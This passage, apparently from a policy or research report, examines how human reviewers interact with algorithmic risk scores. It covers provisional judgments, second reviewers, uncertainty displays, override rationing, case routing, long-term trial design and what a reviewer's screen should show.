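One remedy is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the algorithm's output. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who had to give a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. The extra step did not lengthen the task. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including having them make an initial decision without it, with 199 participants. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them least.

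Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the score evidently reduces its influence but does not make them better at knowing when to override it. This should help where people defer too much, but it could do harm in US federal probation or among the weaker bail judges, where departures from the score already make predictions worse.

A reviewer who makes her own estimate before seeing the score must also avoid treating the two as independent evidence when both come from the same file. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists make this mistake and also give the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. It might work better to ask a reviewer to list the relevant facts before she sees the score, then show her which of them the score already counts, though nobody seems to have tested this.

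### Written reasons and a second approval

Some laboratory evidence supports requiring reviewers to give reasons. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that students using a flight simulator showed less automation bias when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance. But US federal probation already requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and its overrides still did harm. Nobody has compared the same system with and without those requirements, so the overrides might have been worse without them.

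A second reviewer can help a lot if her errors are independent of the first reviewer's. The better reviewer in the benefits example confirms 90% of the true flags and 30% of the false ones. Suppose two such reviewers work separately and the agency acts on a flag only if both confirm it.

| | True flags confirmed | False flags confirmed | Share of confirmations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 720 | 1,485 | 33% |
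| Two independent reviewers | 648 | 446 | 59% |

The agency misses 72 more wrong claims and spares about 1,040 honest claimants. But two colleagues who read the same file and both overestimate how common fraud is will often make the same mistake. If the second sees the first's decision and simply endorses it, the top row still applies.

The European Union paper distinguishes reviewers who work in sequence from those who work in parallel without seeing each other's answers. It cites Schikora for the general value of a second reviewer, which is an odd choice because that experiment concerned bribery, and corrupt decisions became more common when two people decided together. The AI Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera, where at least two people must separately confirm a match.

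### Showing uncertainty

A score looks more definite than it is, since another equally good model might have scored the same person differently. Lee and colleagues tested whether such differences affect decisions, using 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models from slightly different years of past admissions. Each rated an applicant's chance of admission from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, along with the full application.

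Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown to officers and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown. The gap of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions barely depended on which model had produced the score.

However, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. With an admission rate near 4%, an effect at the upper end would raise an applicant's chance of admission by more than a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out a large influence, but not one that would matter to applicants.

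The officers may also have made little use of the score. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the scores mattered. But the models had learned from similar applications to predict officers' decisions, so the same pattern would appear if nobody had looked at the scores. The university also attached no cutoff or default to the scores, so the result may not carry over to a benefits office where a flag stops a payment.

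The officers never saw a range or a warning that another model disagreed, so the experiment does not test whether showing uncertainty helps. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this by displaying an AI's confidence in each prediction. People's trust then matched the AI's reliability better, but their decisions did not become more accurate. The researchers suggest that accuracy also depends on whether people know things that could offset the AI's errors. Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists, who had no such knowledge, did better with a plain yes or no based on a 50% cutoff than with a probability.

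### Rationing overrides

A limit on overrides is meant to make reviewers save them for the cases that matter most. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out mathematically when a caseworker should use a limited number of overrides. She has K overrides for T cases, which arrive one at a time. For each case, she sees how much good an override would do and must either use one or save it for a later case.

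Suppose a reviewer has one override left and two cases to review. Half of all cases gain nothing from an override, a quarter gain 2 and a quarter gain 10. The expected gain from saving the override for the last case is 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 3, so she should use it on the first case if the gain there is 10, but not if it is 2. If the possible gains were 5 and 7 instead of 2 and 10, the expected gain from saving it would still be 3, and she should use it on the first case if the gain there is 5 or 7.

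In general, she should override when the gain exceeds the value of keeping the override for later:

override if gain > V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1)

Here t is the number of cases left, including this one, k is the number of overrides left, and V is the total benefit she can expect from a given position. The paper proves that how often she should override depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and doesn't change if all the gains are multiplied by the same factor. She should save her overrides if a few cases have very large gains, and use them early if most gains are similar.

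The model assumes that the caseworker can correctly judge the gain from each override, an assumption that combines the second and third premises of the argument for overrides. An officer who overestimates danger would use her ration of overrides on the cases that alarm her most. The ration would limit the number of her mistakes, but it would not help her choose better cases.

Pokharel and colleagues compare the theory with records from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers had no formula and no ration, so the researchers reconstructed the usual rule with a decision tree and counted departures from it as overrides. The odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter against the rule were 19% lower after a week in which more people than usual had left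 transitional housing. The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

Caseworkers apparently respond to scarcity, though staffing and the mix of households could explain the Monday pattern. The records can't be used to test whether a cap improves decisions, because nobody imposed one. The Allegheny hotline is the closest real example because its capacity for investigations is roughly fixed, but it had no comparison group without that limit.

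### Sending only uncertain cases to people

Routing goes further than rationing because the system picks the cases a human will see. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) built a method that learns from past cases when to rely on an AI and when to defer to a clinician. Applied to British mammography records, it would have produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Agarwal and colleagues also favour dividing cases between radiologists and AI. They found that giving a case to a radiologist with AI help is rarely the best option unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's prediction with their own judgement properly.

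The mammography result comes from a simulation that used readings clinicians made while seeing every kind of case. Clinicians who received only the doubtful images would face a different base rate, and Epping and colleagues' contests suggest that this could change how readily they see cancer. A routing scheme could therefore change the human judgement it was designed around.

Routing also depends on the system detecting cases it can't judge reliably. The European Union paper warns that many systems can't do this, or have no way to hand a case over. The bank's system recorded the German man nearing retirement as having no income, so his case would have looked like a clear refusal. Disagreement between similar models might be a better sign that a case needs review than closeness to the cutoff, but it would not have helped him, because every model would have used the same wrong income.

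Under the UK draft guidance, cases that no human sees still count as solely automated. An agency that routes 14% of its claims to staff must still provide the safeguards to people in the other 86% if the decisions are significant.

### Why one-off experiments mislead about repeated use

Most of these experiments last an hour or a few weeks, whereas a caseworker may use the same score for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. People may come to trust a tool too much, tire of its alerts, or learn when it is reliable.

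Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a trial should separate. Invented accuracy figures for one group of reviewers make them easier to follow.

| Situation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 70% |
| Using the tool for the first time | 76% |
| Using the tool after a year with it | 68% |
| Working without the tool after a year with it | 65% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain on first use, 6 percentage points. The *habituation effect* is the change between first use and long-term use, a loss of 8 points. The *global effect* is the sum of these two, a loss of 2 points compared with never having had the tool. The *skilling effect* is the change in unaided judgement, a loss of 5 points. A one-day experiment would measure only the 6-point gain, so its results would favour adopting the tool.

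A longer trial can also mislead if it randomises cases instead of reviewers. Suppose a reviewer would be right in 70% of her files if she never used the tool. In the trial she sees the score for a random half of her files, and her habits change as much as in the table. By the end she is right in 68% of the files with a score and 65% of those without, so the tool seems to add 3 points even though her accuracy has fallen in both groups.

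Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomly assigning reviewers to always have the tool, never have it, or start or stop using it at staggered dates. An agency could introduce a new review screen in the same way at little extra cost, since it would probably phase the screen in anyway.

Some review designs try to keep reviewers alert over time. Airport X-ray systems insert fictional threats among real bags and immediately tell screeners whether they spotted them. The UK regulator's toolkit suggests similar "mystery shopping" for human reviewers. But if 1% of a caseworker's real flags are wrong and planted errors raise the share she sees to 10%, she may learn to expect that higher rate and reverse too many real flags.

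### What a reviewer's screen would have to show

For the man with a 6% risk and a 20% cutoff for closer supervision, a useful screen would show the officer that, of 1,000 people with similar scores whose cases reached officers in the same way, 60 were arrested within 24 months. It would show the cutoff as 200 in 1,000 and list the facts already in the score. It would also show that a new fact justifies moving him to closer supervision only if it is at least about four times as common among people with his score who are arrested as among those who aren't.

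The table gives a fuller list. "Tested" means that an experiment has measured the item's effect on estimates or decisions. None of these experiments measured whether the item made overrides of a risk score more accurate.

| Item on the screen | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exact outcome, period and population | Prevents use of a rate for something else | Inference |
| Base rate among cases that reached the reviewer the same way | Gives the right starting point for the group | Stating a base rate: tested on estimates. Choosing this group: inference |
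| Local outcome rate for people with this score, with its margin of error | Gives the right starting point for the person | Showing a probability: tested on decisions. Local rate and margin: inference |
| Cutoff as a probability | Shows how far the case is from a different decision | Inference |
| Facts the score already counts | Prevents double counting | Inference from override records |
| Strength of evidence needed to cross the cutoff | Separates a broken leg from a weak hint | Inference from Bayes' rule |
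| Reviewer's own view, recorded before the score appears | Reduces deference | Tested; it reduced agreement with right and wrong advice alike |
| Reason for the override, with prediction, mercy and data errors kept apart | Allows a fair check later | Inference |
| Results of earlier overrides made for the same reason | Teaches which facts predict the outcome | Inference; a running table of results improved estimates in a laboratory task |

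For high-side overrides and unchallenged refusals, the last item should be marked "result unknown", because readers could take an empty field to mean that there were no mistakes.

Most of this list is irrelevant to an entitlement formula. The caseworker needs the recorded facts, their sources and the legal rule, along with the error rate from a random check of similar decisions. In Michigan, a note that the system had averaged the claimant's quarterly wages would have been more useful than any probability.

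A screen with all nine items might also do worse than a simpler one, since few caseworkers have time to weigh a likelihood ratio for each file. An agency could start with the local outcome rate and the list of facts the score already counts. These address the two errors most clearly suggested by override records and studies of base rates. The agency could then add other items only if a staggered trial shows that they improve overrides.
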